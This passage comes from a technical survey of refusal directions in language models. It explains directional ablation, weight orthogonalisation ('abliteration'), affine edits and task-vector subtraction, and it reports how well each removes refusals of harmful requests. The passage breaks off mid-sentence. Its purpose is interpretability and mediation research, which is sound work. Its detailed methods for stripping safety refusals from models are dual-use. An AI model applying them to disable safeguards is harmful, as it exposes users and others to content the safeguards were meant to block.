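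Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful prompts that a model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused, using three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template, just before the reply. At each position, they checked whether the activations for these prompts were more similar to the average for harmful prompts that the model refused or to the average for harmless prompts that it accepted. At the end of the instruction, prompts grouped by whether they were harmful. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused, though in Llama-2 this change appeared only in the later layers.

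The template tokens also affect behaviour. Removing those after the instruction lowered refusal of harmful requests from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama-3 and by about 15 points in the other two models. These models seem to compute much of the decision to refuse after processing the request.

Zhao and colleagues computed a difference in means at each position to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama-2 the two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, yet adding either could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94 per cent of cases and adding the refusal direction in up to 100 per cent, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. A direction can therefore pass the sufficiency test because it makes a request look harmful to the model.

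To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues described a request to the model and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding a direction that represents harmfulness should change the answer for a harmless request to "Certainly". In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction did this, while adding the refusal direction mostly left the answers at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

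The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because the same vector that makes the model decline ordinary requests makes it say "Certainly" here. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but steering towards refusal would also make a word like "No" more likely. Subtracting the refusal direction did tend to turn "No" into "Certainly" on harmless requests, so the direction may partly affect the choice between yes and no as words. In the online discussion of a post about the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked what would happen without the forced choice, and was told that outputs become mixed and the model sometimes ignores the question and declines.

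Removing the refusal direction could therefore make a model more likely to answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question about itself, regardless of what it has detected. This is another reason to include the untreated condition.

A mediation test also has to distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, because harmfulness comes earlier in the causal chain. Removing the harmfulness direction may change how the model interprets the question, which can affect everything that depends on that interpretation, including warnings in an otherwise full answer. Removing the refusal direction should leave the interpretation intact. The two seem separable in practice, since Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models until they accepted harmful requests and found the harmfulness signal almost unchanged.

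Some of Arditi and colleagues' directions may represent refusal and others harmfulness. In nine of the 13 models, the selected direction came from the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. In three (Yi 6B and both Llama-3 models), it came from the first template token, right after the position where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness. A researcher who reuses those directions should run a check like the "Certainly" question before describing the mediator as refusal.

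### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step to meet three aims: removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave other answers unchanged. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction meets these aims. Such a region is a *cone*,

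$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda_k b_k \;:\; \lambda_k \ge 0\Big\},$$

without the zero vector, where the $b_k$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Performance got worse as they added dimensions, more quickly in smaller models.

It may seem odd that removing any one of several perpendicular directions can stop refusal. A toy model shows how it could happen. Let a harmful request produce the activation $(1, 1, 1)$, and let the model refuse whenever the three coordinates add up to more than 2.5. Removing the first coordinate leaves a sum of 2, so the model complies. If $q = (q_1, q_2, q_3)$ is any unit vector without negative coordinates, removing the component along it leaves

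$$3 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)^2 \le 2,$$

because the square of the sum is at least 1. The whole cone therefore passes the removal test. Yet the model in this example responds to a single quantity, the sum, which corresponds to the single direction $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$. A cone is thus compatible with a single underlying refusal direction, and finding one isn't enough to refute Arditi and colleagues.

The example also shows that a behaviour can disappear while most of its signal remains. Removing the first coordinate ends refusal but leaves two thirds of the sum. If hedging depended on the same sum and began at a lower threshold, the edited model would stop refusing but still hedge.

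In the toy model, a direction perpendicular to $(1, 1, 1)$ has no effect on refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore had stronger evidence when they found an effective direction perpendicular to the difference in means. Removing one of two perpendicular directions doesn't change the component along the other at the edited layer, but later layers transform the edited activation and can change that component. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed either direction, the component along the other became weaker in later layers. The new direction might therefore have affected refusal only by weakening the component along the difference in means.

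They answered this with a stricter requirement, *representational independence*. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer they examine,

$$\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu}, \lambda\big),$$

and the same holds with $\lambda$ and $\mu$ exchanged. Removing one direction then doesn't alter how strongly the activations express the other. They found several directions that approximately met this requirement and still lowered refusal more than random ones did, though each further direction had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together lowered refusal further, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference in means. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

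This is good evidence that refusal doesn't depend on one direction alone, at least in that model. The number of distinct mechanisms remains uncertain. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction using the same target replies, which they had produced by removing or adding the difference in means, and this may have made the results more similar.

With several directions, the comparison in the edited model no longer gives the direct effect with refusal held at zero. Let $M_1$ be the component that the edit removes and $M_2$ the refusal that remains. The gap between treated and untreated prompts in the edited model is

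$$E\big[Y(1,\,0,\,M_2(1,0))\big] - E\big[Y(0,\,0,\,M_2(0,0))\big],$$

where $M_2(x, 0)$ is the value of the second component under treatment $x$ once the first is zero. If the treatment still changes $M_2$, this gap includes an effect of refusal. A researcher who found the gap unchanged might conclude that refusal plays no part, when in fact the treatment acts through a refusal direction that nobody removed.

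### Different kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues built their direction from harmful requests, but many of the denials that researchers want to test have nothing to do with harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The refused prompts included several kinds of harmful request, requests for professional advice, requests that omit necessary information, requests that need abilities the model lacks, "humanizing" requests that treat the model as if it had a body or a personal life, and harmless prompts that look dangerous.

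In Gemma, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for different types of safety refusal were more similar to one another than to the directions for refusals based on missing information or abilities.

Adding the directions had much the same effect whichever type they came from. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse, and chose them so that the intact model refused 50 per cent of each half. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93 per cent of those it should answer. They compare this to a single control knob. The directions were added strongly enough that the model refused nearly everything, so differences between them could hardly show, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off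 at lower strengths. One clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left refusal almost unchanged, at 50 and 47 per cent for the two halves.

The directions differed more in the wording they produced. Adding the direction for humanizing requests made the model stress that it isn't human, and adding the one for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Adding directions for harmful requests made it give moral judgements or mention danger and the law.

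Removing the directions gave different results from adding them. Joad and colleagues took prompts the intact models had refused and counted how many the edited models no longer refused. The first two rows below summarise the results for the 11 separate directions, and the last row is for a direction they computed from a mix of all prompt types.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
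|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 types | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Most effective of the 11 types | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all types | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Removing most of the directions reduced refusal very little, while removing the mixed direction eliminated most of it. Joad and colleagues infer that the types of refusal share a common core. To support this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, and found that some features recur across types while others belong to one style or topic. A common core would explain why adding any of the directions works, since each contains some of the core, and why removing one has less effect, since it takes away only part of the core.

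Some of Joad and colleagues' removal results are hard to reconcile. They write that removing the main safety direction made refusals of safety-related prompts collapse, while 30 to 50 per cent of refusals remained for types such as humanizing and incomplete requests. But in the figures behind the table, removing the same direction eliminated only 1.8 per cent of refusals in Gemma and 12.5 per cent in Qwen. The way they chose directions may be part of the reason. Arditi and colleagues selected the candidate that removed refusal best, whereas Joad and colleagues fixed one layer and token position for each model and used it for all 11 types, so some of their directions may be poor candidates. Joad and colleagues present these interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant and don't claim to establish mediation.

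A direction from harmful requests is therefore a doubtful choice for testing whether refusal causes a model to deny having feelings. A direction from humanizing prompts is closer to the question, but it may remove even fewer refusals. The mixed direction looks best on these figures, though it still left between 13 and 31 per cent of the refusals in place. The safest course is to count the refusals that remain on the same questions the test will use.

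### When refusal turns into deflection

Counting refusal phrases can overstate how much an edit changes a model's behaviour, because a model that no longer refuses may deflect instead, as Gemma did when Khindkar and Povarova asked about its system prompt. The count also overstated the change for harmful requests, though by less. It fell from 100 to 55 per cent when Khindkar and Povarova disabled the features linked to harmful content. The automated judge classed 70 per cent of the edited model's replies as refusals, 5 per cent as deflections and 25 per cent as neither, so refusals and deflections together fell by 25 points, compared with 45 for the phrase count. The same edit at a later layer produced more deflection, at 15 per cent, and some replies changed from "I cannot" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous.

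These edits disabled 250 features of a sparse autoencoder at one layer, which is a different operation from removing one direction at all layers, so the figures aren't a guide to how much deflection to expect after a directional ablation. But Arditi and colleagues met the same difficulty. When they asked an edited Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it offered to help, then explained that no such evidence exists. The reply contained no refusal phrase and nothing harmful. An edited Qwen model opened with a refusal and then provided the requested content anyway. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored refusal phrases and harmful content separately.

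Khindkar and Povarova also showed that a direction can change the form of a refusal without changing whether the model refuses. They added the harmful-minus-harmless direction while Gemma-2-9B answered questions about its system prompt. The rate of safety words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.1 to 2.2. The model still refused more than 80 per cent of the time, but it now cited preventing harm instead of being a language model. The list of safety words included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals.

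A mediation test on such questions needs to distinguish at least three outcomes: open refusal, deflection and an actual answer. If the edit only replaces refusals with deflections, a measure of knowledge or detection will hardly change. When questions have correct answers, scoring the answers avoids this problem because a deflection gets no credit. Claims about inner states have no answer key, so someone has to read the replies or use a judge that can tell a deflection from an answer.

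### Reasoning models

All the experiments described so far used models that start their reply straight after the prompt. Reasoning models first write a *chain of thought*, a passage in which they work through the request and may decide whether to refuse. There is still little evidence on how this changes refusal directions. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) identified three separable directions in one such model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. One represents an assessment of harmfulness that forms before any reasoning, another tracks whether the chain of thought fits the prompt, and the third is an ordinary refusal direction.

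The refusal direction separated the prompts best, but steering along it controlled behaviour poorly and made the model deliberate endlessly. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed behaviour smoothly, although strong steering damaged the model's abilities. Steering along the direction for the fit between prompt and reasoning changed how much the model relied on its chain of thought. Steering one way led to immediate compliance, and the other way led to self-doubt and loops.

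Good separation between the two sets of prompts is weak evidence that refusal depends on a direction. Khindkar and Povarova point out that with 10 prompts in each set and activations of 3,584 numbers, any linear classifier can separate the sets perfectly. Arditi and colleagues' 256 training prompts are also few compared with the thousands of numbers in a large model's activations. A direction should be called a "refusal direction" only if it affects refusal on new prompts, and the GPT-OSS result suggests that in reasoning models even a direction that separates the sets well may not.

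The shortcut for choosing candidate directions also doesn't work as intended in a reasoning model, because the first token after the prompt usually belongs to the chain of thought. That token's probability is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse in its final answer. Researchers would have to let the model finish reasoning and then score that answer.

An edit can change a model's answer directly, or indirectly by changing the chain of thought that the model writes first. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher could give the intact and edited models the same chain of thought and compare their answers. This test would miss any refusal that arises from the model's own reasoning, and the supplied text can itself influence the answer, as any change to the prompt can.

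Runs that never reach an answer are neither refusals nor compliance, so they need their own category in both conditions. If the treatment makes them more common, dropping them distorts the comparison just as dropping refusals does.

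## Removing a direction from activations or from weights

Once researchers have a direction, they can take it out of the activations while the model runs, or change the weights so that no layer writes along it. *Directional ablation*, the method for activations, subtracts the component along the unit vector $\hat r$ from an activation $x$:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\mathsf T} x).$$

If $\hat r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $x = (5,\ 10)$, the projection is $3 + 8 = 11$ and the component along $\hat r$ is $(6.6,\ 8.8)$. Subtracting that component gives the edited activation $x' = (-1.6,\ 1.2)$, whose projection is zero. This is the smallest change that brings the projection to zero, because it leaves the part of $x$ perpendicular to $\hat r$ unchanged. The change can still be large. Here the length of the activation falls from about 11.2 to 2.

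Arditi and colleagues remove the direction at every token and in every layer. The reason, according to *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), is that later layers can write a component again if researchers remove it at only one layer. That paper takes a direction from layer 40 and removes it at all 80 layers of the model. By contrast, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, edited a single layer near the middle, arguing that no information can bypass an edit to the whole residual stream. This is true of the component they changed, but later layers can still compute refusal again from the components they left unchanged.

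### The same edit in the weights

Attention and the MLP each end in an output matrix $W$, which turns an internal vector $t$ into the vector $Wt$ that the layer adds to the residual stream. *Weight orthogonalisation* changes this matrix to

$$W' = W - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\mathsf T} W),$$

which removes the component along $\hat r$ from each of its columns. With the same $\hat r$ as before,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 10 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} -1.6 & 0.8 \\ 1.2 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

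Both columns are now perpendicular to $\hat r$. Since $W't$ is always a weighted sum of the columns, its projection onto $\hat r$ is zero for every input $t$. For $t = (1,\ 1)$, the intact matrix outputs $(7,\ 11)$, which has a projection of 13, and the edited matrix outputs $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$, which has a projection of zero.

Arditi and colleagues show that removing a direction from the weights is equivalent to removing it from the activations if researchers orthogonalise everything that writes to the residual stream to that direction. This includes the embedding matrix (which supplies each token's initial vector), the matrix for token positions if the model has one, all the attention and MLP output matrices, and any biases (constants that a layer adds to its output).

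The proof follows the stream from one write to the next. Suppose that the model with edited activations and the model with edited weights have reached the same activation $x$, with $\hat r^{\mathsf T} x = 0$. The next component reads the same $x$ in both models, so it computes the same $t$. Directional ablation lets the component add $Wt + b$, where $b$ is the bias, and then removes whatever lies along $\hat r$:

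$$(x + Wt + b) - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}(x + Wt + b) = x + W't + b', \qquad b' = b - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\mathsf T} b).$$

The term $\hat r^{\mathsf T} x$ drops out because it is zero, and the right-hand side is what the model with edited weights computes. The two models therefore still agree after this write, and the projection remains zero. They also agree at the start, since removing the component from a token's embedding gives the same vector as looking up the token in the orthogonalised matrix. So the two models give the same output for every prompt, apart from rounding.

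The equivalence fails if the edit misses a matrix. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, the edit has to cover every expert because any of them could write along $\hat r$. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) used directional ablation to test four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, which has this design.

Some architectures, including Gemma 2, also rescale the coordinates of a component's output before adding it to the stream, which can undo the orthogonalisation. For example, doubling the first coordinate of $(-1.6,\ 1.2)$ gives $(-3.2,\ 1.2)$, whose projection on $\hat r$ is $-0.96$ instead of zero. Measuring the projection in the edited model reveals both kinds of mistake.

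Because the two versions are equivalent, they also have the same side effects. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation typically lowered the four reasoning models' scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30 per cent, and making the same edit in the weights would not have avoided that.

The popular name for the weight edit is *abliteration*. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) uses the word for removing the direction from weight matrices, with a factor that sets the strength of the removal, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses it for an edit of the activations. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone which operation a study performed or at what strength.

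### Where the two edits differ

At partial strength $s$, the activation edit subtracts $s\,\hat r(\hat r^{\mathsf T}x)$ and the weight edit subtracts $s\,\hat r(\hat r^{\mathsf T}W)$. Suppose that three components each write 4 along $\hat r$, so that the projection in the intact model reaches 12, and let $s = 0.5$. The weight edit halves each write and leaves $2 + 2 + 2 = 6$. The activation edit halves everything accumulated so far after each write:

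| | Intact model | Weights at half strength | Activations at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first write | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| After the second write | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| After the third write | 12 | 6 | 3.5 |

In the activation edit, the first write is halved three times and the last only once. For writes $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the two edits leave

$$(1-s)\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n} (1-s)^{\,n-k+1} a_k$$

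respectively. With $s = 1$ both sums are zero. With $s = 0.5$ the difference grows with depth. A model with 32 layers makes 65 writes, two per layer and one for the embedding. If each were 4, the intact projection would be 260, the weight edit would leave 130, and the activation edit would leave about 4. "Half strength" in activations can thus be nearly complete removal.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes the general difference behind this. A layer turns $x$ into $x + F(x)$. Fine-tuning the layer's weights can change only $F(x)$, whereas an edit to its output applies to the whole sum, including what earlier layers wrote. The arithmetic above also assumes that the writes stay the same, but in a real model, later components read the edited stream and may write more or less as a result.

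A partial edit also estimates a different causal quantity. In the invented example from the section on direct and indirect effects, the number of denials was $10 + 5X + 4M + 2XM$, and a mention of feelings ($X = 1$) raised refusal strength $M$ from 0 to 5. If an edit halves $M$, the mention still raises it from 0 to 2.5, and denials increase by 20, from 10 to 30. The controlled direct effect at $M = 2.5$ is only 10, because it holds the mediator fixed, whereas under the partial edit the mediator still varies with the treatment.

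The equivalence also fails when researchers remove a different direction at each layer. Suppose the first layer's direction is $(1,\ 0)$, the second layer's is $(0,\ 1)$, and each layer writes $(4,\ 4)$ to a stream that starts at zero. Editing the activations leaves $(0,\ 4)$ after the first layer. The second layer's write makes this $(4,\ 8)$, and removing the second direction leaves $(4,\ 0)$. With edited weights, the first layer writes $(0,\ 4)$ and the second writes $(4,\ 0)$, which add up to $(4,\ 4)$. The results differ because only the activation edit removes what the first layer wrote along the second direction. Neither edit removes the first direction from the final activation. The problem would be smaller if neighbouring layers had similar directions instead of the perpendicular ones used here.

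For Gemma3-27B, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* computed a separate direction for each of the model's 62 layers and removed it at strengths that varied between regions of the network. An automated search chose the strengths by scoring replies to harmful requests for harmfulness and coherence. Because both the direction and the strength varied, removal from activations here is not equivalent to removal from weights. A version with edited weights would need its own tests before anyone assumed that it behaved the same way.

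*Steer2Edit* (2026) gives each component of the model its own weight change $\lambda\,u\,k^{\mathsf T}$, where $u$ is the direction it writes along, $k$ determines which inputs trigger it, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Weight orthogonalisation is the case with $u = \hat r$, $k = W^{\mathsf T}\hat r$ and $\lambda = -1$ for every component. Letting $\lambda$ differ between components may disturb the model less, but the edit then no longer holds the activations' projection onto $\hat r$ at a fixed value.

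### Zero or the harmless mean

Setting the projection to zero is not the same as switching refusal off, because zero has no special significance in the model. Marshall and colleagues point out that a network usually has some baseline level of a behaviour rather than none, and that its activations often lie far from the origin. If harmless prompts have an average projection of 6 on the refusal direction, the projection may rarely or never be zero in normal use.

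Their alternative, *affine concept editing*, sets the component to its average on harmless prompts. If $\mu$ is the mean activation on those prompts, the edit is

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\mathsf T} x) + \hat r\,(\hat r^{\mathsf T} \mu).$$

With $x = (5,\ 10)$ and $\mu = (6,\ 3)$, the harmless projection is $3.6 + 2.4 = 6$, and the edited activation is $(-1.6,\ 1.2) + (3.6,\ 4.8) = (2,\ 6)$. The edit lowers the projection from 11 to 6. A typical harmless prompt already has a projection of 6, so this edit leaves its activation unchanged, while plain ablation would move it by 6.

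Researchers can also build the affine edit into the weights. After full orthogonalisation, no component writes along $\hat r$, so any constant added along $\hat r$ stays in the residual stream until the output. If the harmless average differs between layers, each layer's bias can add the change from the previous layer.

Marshall and colleagues write that plain ablation makes "certain models" produce nonsense, but they document only one, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. When asked for something harmful, the model returned a string of numbers, punctuation and word fragments after plain ablation, and a coherent reply after the affine edit. They inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. RWKV is a recurrent network, which carries a running state from token to token instead of attending to earlier tokens, so this result doesn't establish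 that transformers have the same problem.

Better evidence for transformers comes from Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, who studied edits after the last layer. An edit there can influence the next token only through the scores that the model gives to each token in its vocabulary, so they could work out its effect exactly. Let $\ell(x)$ be the list of scores, $d$ the number of coordinates in $x$, and $f$ a fixed list that says how much the direction raises or lowers each token's score. Removing $\hat r$ ranks the tokens by

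$$\ell(x) - \sqrt{d}\,\cos(x, \hat r)\, f.$$

Removing the refusal direction does not change an activation whose cosine with it is zero. But last-layer activations cluster around a shared direction far from the origin, and if the refusal direction overlaps with that shared direction, its cosine with the activations is non-zero even on ordinary prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average cosine on harmless prompts was $-0.28$, and plain ablation changed 44 per cent of the answers to them. In Gemma-2-9B, it reduced half of the outputs to repetition.

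Dang and Ngo corrected this by removing the shared part from the direction. This reduced the share of changed harmless answers in Llama-3.2-3B to 26 per cent and the collapses in Gemma-2-9B to 1 per cent. In the models with a large overlap, Marshall and colleagues' correction, applied at the same place, changed a share of harmless answers 39 to 46 percentage points higher than Dang and Ngo's did. It isn't clear how well this comparison applies to the middle layers, where Marshall and colleagues made their edit.

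The two replacement values also estimate different causal effects. Ablation to zero estimates the controlled direct effect at zero. Fixing the projection at the mean for harmless prompts comes closer to the natural direct effect if those prompts are the untreated versions of the test questions. In the earlier example with an untreated refusal strength of 1, ablation to the mean gives the natural direct effect of 7, whereas ablation to zero gave 5. The match is exact because every untreated prompt in that example has the same refusal strength, but real prompts will vary. Ablation to a mean taken from unrelated everyday instructions, such as requests for recipes, can't be interpreted as approximating the natural direct effect.

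The affine edit doesn't guarantee that refusal stops. In Llama 3 8B, Marshall and colleagues got the most consistent control over refusal when they pushed the component somewhat past the harmless mean. They suggest that their direction may be flawed or that the edit may leave some information about refusal in place.

### Adding or subtracting a direction

*Activation addition*, which Arditi and colleagues used to induce refusal, adds a fixed vector to the activations, usually at one layer. Subtracting the difference in means reduces refusal instead. Suppose the average projection is 11 on the harmful prompts and 6 on the harmless ones, so that the difference in means has length 5. The edits then change the two averages as follows:

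| Edit | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Full ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation to the harmless mean | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Subtracting the difference in means | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Subtraction brings harmful prompts to the ordinary harmless level but pushes harmless prompts below it, so the difference between the two sets stays at 5. This is a serious drawback for a mediation test, because a treatment that acts by changing refusal still does so after the subtraction. An unchanged gap in the outcome would therefore not count against mediation. Subtraction can still show that the behaviour responds to the direction, or raise a reporting rate away from zero so that an effect can be detected.

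Arditi and colleagues compared ablation, subtraction and fine-tuning in Llama-3 8B. They measured how well each edited model predicted the intact model's replies to harmless instructions, using *cross-entropy loss*. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each next token. The last column shows the loss converted back to a typical probability per token.

| Intervention | Replies with refusal phrases | Loss on harmless replies | Typical token probability |
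|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.195 | 82% |
| Directional ablation | 1% | 0.213 | 81% |
| Subtracting the direction | 1% | 0.441 | 64% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 0.273 | 76% |

All three interventions almost eliminated refusal phrases on harmful requests, but subtraction altered the model's replies to harmless requests far more than ablation did. Ablation and subtraction showed the same pattern in each of the 13 models. Reporting only the fall in refusals would not reveal this difference.

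An ablation can change the wording of replies even when loss is low. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 replies in one half of the test and 44 out of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study persisted. Removing the fitted direction changed every reply and eliminated most of that behaviour. A change in wording after an ablation is therefore not evidence that the direction mattered to the behaviour.

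### Training against the behaviour

Researchers can also train a model not to refuse or deny, for example by preference optimisation on pairs in which the preferred reply doesn't refuse. The training specifies which reply is preferred, but not which weights or internal variables should change. The model could learn to refuse less, agree more, write longer replies, or imitate some other feature that the preferred replies share.

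Arditi and colleagues' comparison includes an example, although they fine-tuned the model to imitate replies instead of training it on preferences. They trained Llama-3 8B on 243 harmful requests with replies written by Mistral 7B. This lowered the model's loss on a standard set of instructions and replies from 1.912 to 1.626, whereas ablation raised it slightly. Arditi and colleagues suspect that Mistral's replies resemble the ones in that set. If so, Llama learned some of Mistral's style as well as learning to answer harmful requests.

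The content of the pairs matters even more for questions about inner states. If the preferred replies include "yes, I notice something", training can make a model produce that sentence even when it notices nothing. Using pairs about unrelated subjects reduces this risk, and trials without a treatment can reveal such false reports. The later test case on injected thoughts includes fine-tuning of this kind against denial.

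*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into the weights of models with up to 14 billion parameters and then fine-tuned all their weights. The edit remained in the weights even in runs where the steered behaviour reverted. The paper hypothesises that the direction had stopped mediating the behaviour, but didn't test this. If an edited model is trained further, an ablation study therefore needs to measure refusal again, because checking the weights isn't enough.

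### Subtracting a learned weight difference

*Task arithmetic*, which *WAQS* (2026) groups with the methods that edit weights without further gradient-based training, treats the result of an earlier fine-tuning as something to add or subtract. If $\theta_0$ stands for all the weights of the original model and $\theta_1$ for those of a copy fine-tuned to show a behaviour, the *task vector* and the edited model are

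$$\tau = \theta_1 - \theta_0, \qquad \theta' = \theta_0 - \lambda\tau,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. To remove refusal, researchers would train a copy to refuse more and then subtract what it learned. The edit doesn't depend on the prompt, as with weight orthogonalisation, but it isn't confined to one direction in the residual stream. It also subtracts whatever else the copy learned, such as the topics, tone and length of the training replies.

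*Contrastive weight steering* tries to cancel these extras with two fine-tuned copies, one trained to refuse and the other to comply. Write $\theta_+ = \theta_0 + c + u$ for the refusing copy and $\theta_- = \theta_0 + c + v$ for the complying one, where $c$ is what both learned. The difference is

$$\theta_+ - \theta_- = u - v,$$

from which $c$ has gone. This is the same idea as the difference in means, with weights in place of activations, and it has the same weakness. Anything that consistently accompanies refusal in the training replies, such as brevity or a moral tone, remains in the difference.

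*C-ΔΘ* (2026) used contrastive weight steering to make models refuse harmful requests and compared it with its own technique, which edits only a selected part of the network. When the two were matched on refusal of harmful requests, contrastive weight steering almost always made models refuse more harmless ones. The developers of the competing technique ran this comparison using their own version of contrastive weight steering, and they tested adding refusal rather than removing it. The result is still a reason to check harmless prompts when researchers subtract the weight difference.

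Task arithmetic can change one behaviour alone only if different directions in weight space control the model's behaviour on different tasks, so that moving along one leaves the other tasks unchanged. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) calls this property *weight disentanglement* and found that a modified form of fine-tuning increased it in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. But even perfect separation between tasks would not isolate refusal as a cause. When a model denies noticing an injected thought, the refusal and any noticing concern the same question, so a weight difference that affected only such questions could still change both.

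## Hedging and admitted ignorance as separate mediators

A researcher who removes refusal can check the edit by counting how many replies are still refusals. Hedging is harder to count because it comes in degrees, from "probably" to "I really couldn't say", and an edit may weaken it without removing it. A hedge can also cover only part of an answer. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) describes a reply that states without hedging that Barack Obama is an American politician and then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". The probability of the first token is a useful shortcut for detecting refusal, but it would miss this hedge because the hedge comes later in the reply.

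Hedges may also be accurate. If the model would give a different year on some other attempts, "I think" correctly signals uncertainty, and deleting it makes the reply more misleading. Other hedges appear regardless of what the model knows. A hedging ablation should remove both kinds without changing the model's actual uncertainty, so researchers have to measure the wording and the uncertainty separately.

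### Measuring the wording and the uncertainty behind it

The simplest measure of wording is a count of hedge words. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method by Tomani and colleagues that counts words from a fixed list. The count is easy to compute and repeatable, but it misses any expression of doubt that isn't on the list, and it gives "perhaps" the same weight as "I very much doubt it".

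Yona and colleagues instead define *decisiveness* as the probability a reader would assign to a claim from the reply alone. In practice, another language model acts as the judge and scores this probability. Ji and colleagues define *verbal uncertainty* as one minus this score, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" is more uncertain than "Bournemouth". Their instructions to the judge include examples with decisiveness scores: 0.8 for an answer with "I think", 0.5 for one that names two possible episodes of a TV series, and 0 for "I don't know which episode". Abstention therefore counts as the extreme form of hedging, and a rise in average verbal uncertainty may mean that the model hedged more or that it answered less often.

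*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared such judges with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 with Yona and colleagues' instructions had a typical error of about 17 points (a mean squared error of 278). A shorter prompt reduced this to about 14 points, and a small model the researchers trained on human ratings had a typical error of about 7. They kept only 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, after dropping those too far from the average, so agreement with ordinary readers is probably worse. A small change in one reply's score therefore means little, though an average over many replies can still be informative.

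To measure the uncertainty itself, researchers can ask the model for a confidence number, or ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* does the second. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. The measure has a blind spot, though. When Ji and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding, all ten samples said that it had no information, so the entropy was 0 although the model didn't know the answer. An edit that stops abstention could therefore raise semantic entropy without changing what the model knows.

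Tao and colleagues compared these measures by how well they track correctness. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The other score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. For GPT-5 mini on two sets of factual questions, the results were:

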